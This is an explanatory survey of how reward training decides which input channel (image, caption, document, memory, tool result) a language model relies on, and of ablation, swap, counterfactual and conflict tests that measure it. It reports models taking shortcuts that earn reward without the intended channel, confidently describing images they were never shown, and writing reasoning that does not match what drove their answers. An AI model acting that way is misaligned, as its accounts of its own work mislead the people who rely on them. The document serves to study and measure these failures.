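# How Training Decides Which Input Channel a Model Relies On

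## When two input channels can both earn the reward

Language models draw on several sources of information when they answer a question. A prompt may contain the question itself, a photograph, a retrieved document and web search results, and the model also has facts it learned from the text it was first trained on. Each of these sources is an input channel. Developers train the model further with a reward, a score that is high for the answers they want. Two channels often lead to the same rewarded answer, and then the reward alone does not determine which one the model will come to rely on.

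Suppose a model receives a photograph of a red bus with the caption "A red bus outside the station" and is asked what colour the bus is. The reward is 1 for "red" and 0 for anything else. The model can get the colour from the pixels, copy it from the caption without using the picture, or sometimes do one and sometimes the other. The table gives the expected reward of these three policies, where a policy is a rule, possibly random, for turning prompts into answers.

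| Policy | Caption and photo agree | Conflict: photo right, caption wrong | Conflict: caption right, photo misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the caption | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reads the photo | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads the caption with probability $\lambda$, otherwise the photo | 1 | $1-\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |

If every caption in the training data is accurate, only the first column matters, and every entry in it is the same.

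Any two channels A and B are redundant if, on every training example, either one alone is enough to work out the rewarded answer. A policy that uses A with probability $\lambda$ and B otherwise then earns $\lambda \cdot 1 + (1-\lambda)\cdot 1 = 1$, whatever $\lambda$ is. This holds even if the probability differs between examples, as when the model uses the photo for buses and the caption for dogs. A policy that reads both channels and checks one against the other also earns 1. The reward therefore doesn't favour any of these policies over the others, but the model's habits before training, its architecture, or how easily it can extract an answer from each channel (the channel's availability) may.

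Exact redundancy is a limiting case. If a share $c$ of the training examples carry a wrong caption and the reward follows the photo, the mixed policy earns $1 - c\lambda$. A model that always copies the caption loses $c$, a small but real penalty when one caption in a hundred is wrong. Once some captions are wrong, each channel's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the rewarded answer, begins to matter.

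In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment very close to the caption example. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), on drawings of labelled points in a coordinate plane. A typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Some runs had only the drawing and the question. Others had the same drawings, reward and training budget, plus a caption that contained the answer. By step 30, the models with captions were answering 97 to 99 per cent of training questions correctly. Ye and colleagues then removed the caption and tested both groups on new drawings, more crowded than any in training. Accuracy had risen by 0.323 in the runs without captions and by 0.120 in the runs with them. Since the models trained with captions still improved on this test, they had probably learned to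 use both the drawing and the caption, not the caption alone.

This is a case of what researchers call shortcut learning. Here, a shortcut is a way of earning the reward that bypasses the channel the designers intended and fails when the channels disagree. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy task in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always in the other two corners. A network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, and testing it on more pictures of the same kind would not show which it had learned. A small fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved.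 A footnote adds that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same detectors all over the picture. The architecture can therefore determine which rule a network learns, even when the data and task stay the same.

They also recount an anecdote about rats with two literal input channels, sight and smell. The rats learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. They had appeared to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, but the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for odour.

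### Early results from visual question answering

The problem first drew sustained attention in visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering free-form questions about pictures. The results that follow are old and come from networks far smaller than current models. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that in the original VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41 per cent of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was the right answer to 39 per cent of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a", without looking at the picture, scored 87 per cent. Part of the cause was that people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture that has none.

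The redundancy here was large but partial, since the question text often, but not always, gave the answer. A network that received only the question scored 48.21 per cent. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge, also received the image and scored 60.36 per cent, so access to the image added about 12 points.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues tried to break the link between question and answer. For each question, they showed crowd workers the 24 pictures most similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the same question had a different answer. This produced a dataset of counterfactual pairs, which share a question but have different pictures, so only the picture can determine which answer is correct. The balancing was imperfect because workers found no suitable picture for 22 per cent of the questions, and about 9 per cent of the pairs had the same answer for both pictures. Models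 trained on the old data lost around six or seven points on the balanced test, and training on the balanced data recovered some of that loss.

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) noted that even after balancing, the training and test questions had similar answer distributions, so any regularities left in the training data still helped a model at test time. They rearranged the same data so that no combination of question type and answer appeared in both training and test. If "What color is the" went with "white" in training, it went with other answers, such as "black", in the test. A model that gave the usual training answer for each question type would be wrong almost every time.

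| Accuracy (%) | Old training data, old test | Old training data, balanced test | Balanced training data, balanced test | Changed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| SAN (question and image) | – | – | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB (question and image) | 60.36 | 54.22 | 59.71 | 36.33 |

The last two columns show that most of what SAN and MCB learned was about questions, even though both had the image in training and testing. SAN, a widely used network of the time with an attention mechanism for locating relevant parts of the picture, lost 27 points, the same as the network that had no picture. MCB lost 23.

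Current models are much better at interpreting images, but they can still answer some visual benchmark questions from the text alone. Ye and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on two visual benchmarks with and without the pictures. Without pictures, the model kept about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK and about two thirds on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such findings, concludes that models often rely more on text than on images when they have both.

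### Memory and tool results as channels

Two channels can also be redundant when the prompt contains only text. If a model is given an encyclopedia page about France and asked for the capital, it can copy "Paris" from the page or recall it from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. What a model knows from its weights is its parametric memory. This memory is not in the prompt, but it counts as a channel because an answer can come from it alone and because it can agree or disagree with the prompt. Researchers can measure it by asking the question with nothing else in the prompt. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) uses the answer to that question as its working definition of parametric knowledge, even if the answer is false. Experimenters cannot simply blank out memory as they can a photograph, so they have to alter the document instead or choose facts too recent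 for the model to have learned.

A prompt stating that the capital of France is London, an example from *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), contradicts what the model has in memory. This is usually called a context–memory conflict, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes from contradictions between two documents and from inconsistencies within memory itself. Ordinary training data contain few such conflicts. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that instruction fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests, can make it rely less on the supplied text. They trace the decline to training examples whose text agrees with what the model already knows, where memory plays the role the caption played in the earlier example. Examples that require the supplied text seem to be scarce, as *On the Loss of Context-awareness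 in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found them rare in each of the three instruction datasets it measured. Training can also make a model rely more on the prompt. In the synthetic training runs of *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), models came to depend on worked examples in the prompt, apparently where following those was easier than learning the rule itself.

The remaining pair is a model's own answer and the result of a tool. An agent (a language model that can call other software) may be able to do a sum by itself and also have a program that does it. As long as the program works, the two agree whenever the model is right. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) made them disagree by planting plausible errors in the tool results given to 14 models. On questions a model had answered correctly by itself, it switched to the false answer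 from a search tool 56.4 per cent of the time on average.

### DPO, RLVR and GRPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers. For a prompt $x$, a person or another model marks one answer, $y_w$, as preferred and another, $y_l$, as rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss, which training makes as small as possible on average over the pairs:

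$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad s_i = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The score $s_w$ measures how far training has raised the preferred answer's probability above the reference, $s_l$ does the same for the rejected answer, and both act as implicit rewards. A training step raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, strongly if the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward and hardly at all once the preferred answer's is clearly higher.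 The prompt $x$ contains both the photo and the caption, and no term in the loss isolates the photo's contribution.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a score for them. The score used to come mainly from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named and defined in *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a program that compares the final number with the known solution. The reward is a constant $\alpha$ for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]$ that grows as the model's distribution of answers moves away from that of a reference model. The reward need not depend on how the model reached its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025)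 describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and proper formatting, and with no constraint on the content of the reasoning.

Most RLVR systems, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt the model produces a group of $G$ answers, which earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is

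$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The group average does the work for which an older algorithm, PPO, needs a separate network. Take four answers, two of them right. The rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1, −1. A right answer from the caption and a right answer from the photo get the same push. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing about correctness. Ye and colleagues give the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers as $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a single answer is right. With their groups of five and a caption good enough for $p = 0.97$, that is about 14 per cent.

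The penalty for leaving the reference model bears directly on the choice between channels. Rafailov and colleagues begin their derivation from the policy that would be ideal under a reward $r$ and such a penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where the sign $\propto$ leaves out a factor that is the same for every answer to the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Consider two responses with equal reward, one that quotes the caption before answering "red" and one that describes the photo. Divide the formula for the first by the formula for the second, and the reward and the common factor cancel. What is left is the ratio the two responses had in the reference model. Ideal training would make both more common at the expense of wrong answers and leave the preference between them where it was. Actual training stops short of the ideal,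 and the formula concerns the text of a response, so it is silent about a bare "red" that could have come from either channel.

### Choosing the intended channel

The intended channel is whichever one the designers choose for the answer to depend on. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution in the stars and moons example is "in the eye of the beholder", even if most people would go by shape. The image is not automatically the intended channel either. Sim and colleagues describe a study in which one group of radiologists labelled scans and another labelled the written reports on them. The two groups disagreed substantially, partly because those with the reports also had the patient's clinical history.

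With documents and tools, there is often no single channel that the model should always follow, because both documents and memory can be wrong or out of date. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that enforcing the document blindly and trusting memory alone can both do harm. The goal is then calibrated weighting, in which the model relies on each channel according to its likely accuracy on the question at hand. Suppose the document is wrong on 10 per cent of questions and memory on 30 per cent, never both at once. Always following the document earns an expected reward of 0.9, always following memory earns 0.7, and choosing between them by coin toss earns 0.8. Since the expected reward is linear in $\lambda$, no constant mixture beats the better of the two pure policies. To do better, the model has to vary its reliance from one question to the next, which requires some sign of which channel is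 wrong.

Models sometimes rely on poor signs of which channel to trust. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families. The tuned versions were much more likely to reject a terse, unsupported falsehood and answer from memory, which the paper treats as the calibrated response. When the same kind of falsehood appeared in a coherent passage with apparent evidence, both versions followed it 88 to 100 per cent of the time.

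Calibration also changes what counts as a failure. In Yang and colleagues' search experiment, models included 68.0 per cent of the plausible false results in their final answers. Yang and colleagues do not treat that figure alone as proof of overreliance, because models are meant to rely on search for questions they cannot answer alone.

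## Tests that show which channel a model is using

A model's reliance on a channel is how much its answers change when that channel changes and the rest of the prompt stays fixed. Accuracy on ordinary inputs can't measure this, because redundant channels lead to the same answer. Researchers have to alter the channel by deleting it, swapping it for another, editing a single fact in it, or making it contradict a second channel. They can also retrain the model without it.

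"The model uses the image" can mean that the model needs the image at test time, that it improved because of images during training, or that its written reasoning accurately describes what it used. None of these implies the others, and each needs a different test.

### Removing a channel

An ablation deletes an input channel or blanks it out. The tester asks the same questions with the picture and then with nothing or a plain grey rectangle instead, and compares the scores. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines the mirage-score as a model's accuracy without the picture divided by its accuracy with it. For four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, the score averaged 70 to 80 per cent over six image and video benchmarks.

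Guessing inflates this ratio. On MMVP, where every question has two options, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scores 0.660 with the picture and 0.500 without it. The ratio is 0.76, although tossing a coin would also score 0.500. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the chance level $c$ from both scores, which gives the chance-corrected blind retention:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

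For multiple-choice questions, $c$ is the average of $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. For free-form answers it is zero. BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse have similar raw ratios, 0.83 and 0.85. After the correction, BLINK's ratio is $(0.409-0.377)/(0.493-0.377)$, or about 0.27, and MathVerse's is $(0.394-0.260)/(0.465-0.260)$, or about 0.66, both computed from the unrounded scores.

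| Multiple-choice benchmark | With image | Blind | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected retention (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| MathVerse | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 (0.57 to 0.74) |
| MMMU | 0.506 | 0.413 | 0.263 | 0.82 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| MathVista | 0.725 | 0.512 | 0.332 | 0.71 | 0.46 (0.35 to 0.56) |
| MMVP | 0.660 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.76 | 0.00 (−0.42 to 0.34) |
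| MMStar | 0.554 | 0.261 | 0.269 | 0.47 | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |

The corrected figure is reliable only if the chance level is right. HallusionBench consists of yes-or-no questions, and the same scores give a retention of 0.79 with chance set at zero and −0.26 with chance set at one half. The ratio also becomes useless when the model barely beats chance with the picture. InternVL3-9B, another open model, scored 0.294 on one set of questions where chance was 0.268. Its retention was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5.

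Models also rarely see blank images. On the geometry problems of Geometry3K, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 0.175 with the diagram, 0.090 with a grey canvas and 0.068 with no image at all. The grey canvas and the missing image remove the same information but give different scores, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. The prompt's wording also affects the score. Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered from the text alone by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this instruction lowered GPT-5.1's score in 23 of the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro and raised it in five, compared with asking the question as if the picture were there. Asking for a guess can therefore understate how much a model can answer from the text alone.

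Training a model on the text alone is a more thorough test. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark can be answered without the images, but much weaker evidence that the other models ignored the X-rays they were given. They may well have used them, since a model can use an image even when the text is enough to answer the question.

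Asadi and colleagues also propose a filter, B-Clean, that drops every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It left about a quarter of the questions on three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of them. GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent on the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, below the 20 per cent expected from random choice among five options. The filter probably explains some of that fall, because it keeps only questions that the models get wrong without the image, and the same wrong guess can mislead a model when it has the image. Asadi and colleagues advise against reading the filtered scores as absolute measures.

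For each question, Ye and colleagues sample 16 answers with the picture and 16 without it. They define the question's visual necessity, $\Delta q_i$, as the share of correct answers with the picture, $b_i$, minus the share without it, $q_{\text{blind},i}$. It is harder to tell whether a single answer depends on the picture. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) class an answer as independent of the image if the model gives it in similar words with and without the picture, and as dependent if the model says it cannot answer when the picture is removed. Often the model answers confidently both times but gives different answers. They class these cases as ambiguous, because the picture may have informed the answer or merely triggered a different guess.

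Documents can also be ablated by replacing the text with an empty string. The models in *DisentQA* (2022) had learned to give two separate answers, one from memory and one from the document. Their memory answers were slightly less accurate with a random document than with an empty one, though neither contained anything useful. An irrelevant document evidently affects the model's answers, so removing a channel and swapping its contents are different tests.

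### Swapping in another example's channel

A swap replaces the picture with a real one from another question. In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) prefer this to blanking the picture because each input still looks normal by itself and only the link between them is lost. They also swap only the questions, and then swap both inputs, which gives a measured baseline instead of a calculated chance level. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a majority vote among three open models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

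| Benchmark | Normal | Wrong picture | Wrong question | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| AI2D | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |
| MMBench (Chinese version) | 80 | 34 | 70 | 28 |
| MMMU | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 |

The models can answer most AI2D questions, which are about science diagrams, even when given the wrong diagram. On MMBench, they do nearly as well when given the wrong question, because the answer options still relate to the picture. In one example, the picture shows two creatures and the options are "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory". The model picks "symbiotic" even when asked where the giraffe is.

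Blind tests cannot detect this kind of shortcut. MMStar excludes questions that a model could answer from the text, so its blind retention in the audit above is close to zero. Madaan and colleagues nevertheless list it among the benchmarks that models can partly answer from the picture and the options, without the right question. Only four of their 23 benchmarks needed both channels. One was POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture and has both "yes" and "no" questions for the same pictures. Another was COCO, although its questions about relative location were an exception. Models got 54 per cent of these right with the wrong picture, against 32 per cent with both channels wrong.

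Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define two measures that compare the right picture with a random one from the same benchmark. The visual reliance score (VRS) is the difference in accuracy, and image sensitivity (IS) is the share of answers that change:

$$\text{VRS} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{swapped}}, \qquad \text{IS} = P(a_{\text{real}} \neq a_{\text{swapped}})$$

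The blank drop is the same difference with a grey image in place of the random one. VRS equals the share of questions the model answers correctly only with the right image, minus the share it answers correctly only with the wrong one. These shares can cancel out. On 100 pathology questions from PathVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 62 correctly with the right images and 62 with the wrong ones, so its VRS was zero. But 42 of its answers changed, so the model was responding to the images without any net gain in accuracy.

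The two measures can also move in opposite directions. On the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, a version of the model trained on medical images had a higher VRS than the original (0.17 against 0.09) but a lower IS (29 against 43 per cent). Zafar and colleagues suggest that better text shortcuts could raise VRS, but this seems unlikely because an answer taken only from the text would be the same for both pictures and would leave VRS unchanged. A simpler explanation is that the trained model changed its answers less often and to better effect. The samples are also small, and the 95 per cent interval for the zero on PathVQA runs from −0.12 to 0.13.

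An unchanged answer may be correct for both pictures. Suppose the question is whether a bone is broken, and a share $p$ of the benchmark's pictures show a break. A perfect reader of X-rays would change its answer after a swap with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half. Zafar and colleagues take an IS below 50 per cent as a sign that answers do not vary with the image, but on yes-or-no questions a perfect reader would also fall below that threshold unless the two answers were equally common.

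Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, uses a related measure for video, the visual-hacking score:

$$\text{VHS} = P(a_{\text{original}} = a_{\text{scrambled}})$$

This test compares a model's answer about a video with its answer when the same video's frames are in random order. The questions have five options, so random answers would agree about 20 per cent of the time, while a model that answers from the question alone would give the same answer both times and score 1. A second indicator marks an answer as hacking if it is both correct and unchanged. Xu chose questions about the order of events, for which frame order ought to matter, but a single frame of a woman drinking tea may show what she did after boiling the kettle. The indicator would then mark an answer based on the video as hacking.

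### Changing one fact

A swap changes everything in the picture at once, and often nobody knows what the right answer to the new combination is. Counterfactual pairs that differ in only one fact avoid this, because the tester knows both correct answers. In one of Ye and colleagues' drawings, the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. That point, K8, lies at (−1, −1) in one version and at (6, −1) in the other, and everything else is the same. The model gets credit only if it answers −1 for the first drawing and 6 for the second. Over $N$ pairs,

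$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

where $C_{j,a}$ is 1 if the model is right about the first picture of pair $j$ and 0 if it is wrong, and $C_{j,b}$ is the same for the second picture.

A model that ignores the picture scores exactly zero if it decodes greedily, meaning that it always picks the most probable next token. Greedy decoding gives identical outputs for identical inputs, and the question is the same for both pictures, so the model gives a single answer $u_j$ to both. No answer is acceptable for both pictures, so $u_j$ is wrong for at least one of them and $C_{j,a}C_{j,b}=0$. Every term in the sum is therefore zero, and so is the average. The same model could reach 50 per cent if each answer were scored separately. A model that ignores the picture can score above zero if it samples its answers at random. For example, one that outputs −1 half the time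 and 6 half the time gets both drawings right in a quarter of attempts.

Without images, the open model Gemma-3 keeps about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions from a public training set, and InternVL3-9B keeps about half. But on 600 pairs of coordinate drawings, both models score zero without images. With images, Gemma-3 scores 0.333 and InternVL3-9B scores 0.681.

A low score is harder to interpret, because a model can fail either by misreading the drawing or by ignoring it. A high score shows that the model used something in the picture, though perhaps not the intended fact. Ye and colleagues checked whether simple classifiers could distinguish the two versions by file size or overall image statistics. Their main result uses only a set of drawings on which these classifiers failed, though other giveaways could remain. They also included pairs in which the picture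 changes but the correct answer doesn't, because a model that changes its answer after every alteration is also misreading the picture.

With documents, the same design can rule out memory as the source of an answer. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) makes two copies of a passage and replaces one name, number or date that answers a question with a different invented value in each. The model cannot have learned either value in earlier training, so if it answers correctly for both copies, the answers must have come from the passages.

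### Setting two channels in conflict

In a conflict test, the channels supply different answers, so the model's choice shows which channel it followed. Goyal, Baek and colleagues report two rates for conflicts between a document and the model's memory. Counterfactual context accuracy is the share of outputs that contain the document's answer, and parametric accuracy is the share that contain the answer from memory. The two need not add up to 1, because an output can contain both answers or neither. An instruction can also conflict with memory. In one of their tests, the model must write a phrase that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", instead of the familiar "fonder".

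A test that sets a document against a model's memory must be built carefully. In some older datasets, a program replaced a name but missed some of its occurrences, so the documents contradicted themselves, and a model that gave the original answer might still have been reading the document. Goyal, Baek and colleagues instead wrote 500 biographies of real people to a fixed pattern, so that a program could replace every occurrence. Language models that write false passages tend to put the answer near the beginning, where it is easy to find, so the researchers varied its position in another dataset. The tester must also confirm that the model has the competing answer in memory. *Encode Once, Answer Many* does this by editing only facts that the model gets right without a document.

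For tool results, Yang and colleagues plant a false value in what the tool returns and measure two conditional probabilities:

$$\text{adoption} = P(\text{final answer uses the false value} \mid \text{the tool returned it})$$

$$\text{override} = P(\text{final answer uses the false value} \mid \text{the tool returned it, and the model is right without tools})$$

A model counts as right without tools if at least two of three attempts are correct. The override rate leaves out questions on which the model may reasonably depend on the tool, so it is closer to what people mean by overreliance. Both rates depend on the kind of false result the tool returns. Yang and colleagues' false results for a question about the German chancellor are the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, the number 11 and the invented name "Teslan Fengrave", and models are much more likely to accept Scholz than the other two.

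Text in a model's own reasoning can conflict with the image. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, put one false statement about the picture at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested ten open models on 3,000 items, with a statement that had no content as the control. On photographs of natural scenes that the models could interpret unaided, accuracy stayed at 94 per cent after the empty statement. After the false one, the models recovered on only 50 per cent of items, compared with 86 per cent when the contrary evidence was text. Because accuracy stayed high in the control, the insertion itself does not explain these failures. They also found that models that accepted the false statement still attended to the image. A plot of a model's attention, which shows where it takes in information, is therefore a poor substitute for changing the input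 and seeing whether the answer changes.

Conflict tests show which channel a model follows when its channels disagree, but the model may work differently when they agree. For example, it might copy the caption whenever the caption is plausible and use the photo only when the caption looks wrong. A conflict test with crude caption errors would then suggest that the model relies on the photo, even though it relies on the caption for almost all other inputs.

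### Training a matched model blind

All of these tests examine a finished model. To find out whether its improvement came from images, researchers train a second model with the same prompts, starting weights, reward and number of steps, but with every training image removed or replaced by a blank. They then give both models real images at test. If $a_0$ is the accuracy before training and $a_{\text{real}}$ and $a_{\text{blind}}$ are the accuracies after the two kinds of training, the gains are $g_{\text{real}} = a_{\text{real}} - a_0$ and $g_{\text{blind}} = a_{\text{blind}} - a_0$. Ye and colleagues use both the ratio and the difference:

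$$\text{recovery share} = \frac{g_{\text{blind}}}{g_{\text{real}}}, \qquad \tau_{\text{vis}} = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{blind}} = a_{\text{real}} - a_{\text{blind}}$$

The second quantity, the visually attributable gain, is the part of the improvement that blind training does not reproduce.

Training a model without images is a different test from removing them at test time, which compares one model's scores with and without images. On Geometry3K, models trained without images made more than half of the usual improvement. Most of that improvement appeared only when they had images at test time, so they needed the images to answer even though they had not learned from any during this training. For example, they may have become better at algebra and applied it to numbers they could already read off a diagram.

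Blind training takes the most compute of these tests because it requires at least one extra training run, and preferably several with different random seeds. Outsiders can seldom do it for a commercial model. The comparison is also harder to interpret when the task is impossible without the picture. On Ye and colleagues' coordinate drawings, the blind model almost never gave a correct answer, so it earned almost no reward for correctness and had little to learn from. The difference between the two models then includes everything the model trained with pictures learned from that reward, and separate tests of each skill are needed to show that the improvement was in finding points in a picture.

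### Checking the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning does not reliably show which channel they used. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models 200 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures, and on average the models described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60 per cent of the time. Their text-only X-ray model also learned to write explanations in visual terms, some of them indistinguishable from the human-written ones. Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that models answer without the picture in two different ways, either from regularities in the text or by forming something like a false image internally. They could partly predict from a model's internal activity which answers would be the same without the picture, but they have not tested whether that activity causes the behaviour.

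A correct answer also doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful to the picture. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) separate the reasoning steps that describe the picture from those that draw conclusions, and have other vision-language models check each description against the image. The unfaithful perception rate is the share of descriptions that fail. Models sometimes reach the right answer through false descriptions, and sometimes describe the picture correctly but still answer wrongly. The check tests whether the descriptions are true, but not whether the answer depended on them. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) similarly distinguishes using the picture as an input from carrying its evidence through the reasoning, and finds that the reasoning largely ignores visual evidence.

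Zafar and colleagues try to connect a model's reasoning text with its behaviour by measuring a hallucinated visual reasoning rate, the share of responses that make a new claim about the picture and give the same answer after the picture is swapped. This measure has the same weakness as image sensitivity, because a model can describe the new picture truthfully and give an answer that happens to be right for both pictures. Mismatches between reasoning and answer are clearer in tool use. When two Qwen models adopted a false result from a calculator program as their answer, their reasoning still mentioned the correct value about two thirds of the time or more.

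A more direct check is whether the model's reasoning predicts what it will do when a channel changes. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a model's reasoning to a simulator, which then predicts the model's answer to an altered question. The alteration may add or remove evidence, change what the user says about the question, or insert a hint. If the model wrote that it was relying on the photo but then follows an altered caption, the simulator will predict the wrong answer. The simulator might also predict correctly by solving the altered question itself, so the test needs a baseline in which the simulator doesn't see the reasoning.

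## Why training favours the channel that is easier to use

Psychologists studied redundant channels long before anyone trained a neural network. In a conditioning experiment, an animal learns that a cue, such as a sound or a light, comes before food or a shock. If two cues always come together, either one predicts the outcome, but animals often learn much more about one of them. Psychologists call this overshadowing. Ivan Pavlov reported that after he trained dogs with a strong and a weak stimulus together, the weak one alone produced no response, although dogs could learn it by itself. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) noted that at least some of Pavlov's dogs had earlier training with the stronger stimulus, and Kamin's own experiments show how much such earlier training matters.

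### Blocking and the Rescorla–Wagner rule

Kamin's rats pressed a bar for food. Four times a day, a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended in a brief shock. Rats that had learned the connection stopped pressing during the signal. If a rat pressed $A$ times in the three minutes before the signal and $B$ times during it, its suppression ratio was $B/(A+B)$. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing completely. The table combines results from that report and from Kamin's *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*. Every group was tested with the light alone.

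| Training trials before the test | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| 8 with noise and light | 0.05 |
| 4 with noise, then 8 with both | 0.26 |
| 16 with noise, then 8 with both | 0.45 |
| 16 with noise, then 24 with both | 0.45 |
| 24 with noise only | 0.44 |

Rats trained with the noise and the light together from the start learned to fear the light. Rats that first had 16 trials with only the noise reacted to the light no more than rats that had never seen it in training, and tripling the number of combined trials made no difference. Kamin called this blocking. The light could also block the noise.

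When the light was first added to the familiar noise, the median ratio of 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15. They had noticed the change, so inattention does not explain the result. Rats could also learn about the light quickly when it provided new information. When Kamin left out the shock after the combined signal, they began treating the combination differently from the noise after a single trial. Kamin suggested that rats learned nothing about the light in the blocking experiment because the noise already predicted the shock.

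The Rescorla–Wagner model turns this idea into a rule. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, give it in this form:

$$\Delta V_X = \alpha_X\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_N V_N\Big)$$

Here $V_X$ is the strength of cue $X$, meaning how strongly it predicts the outcome, and $\Delta V_X$ is its change in one trial. The salience $\alpha_X$ reflects how much attention the cue attracts, $\beta$ is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and $\lambda$ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The sum covers every cue present, so the cues share one error, the part of the outcome that they don't yet predict together.

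Suppose two new cues have saliences of 0.6 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 1. On the first trial the error is 1, so the cues gain 0.6 and 0.2. This leaves an error of 0.2, so on the second trial they gain 0.12 and 0.04.

| After trial | Strong cue | Weak cue | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.240 | 0.040 |
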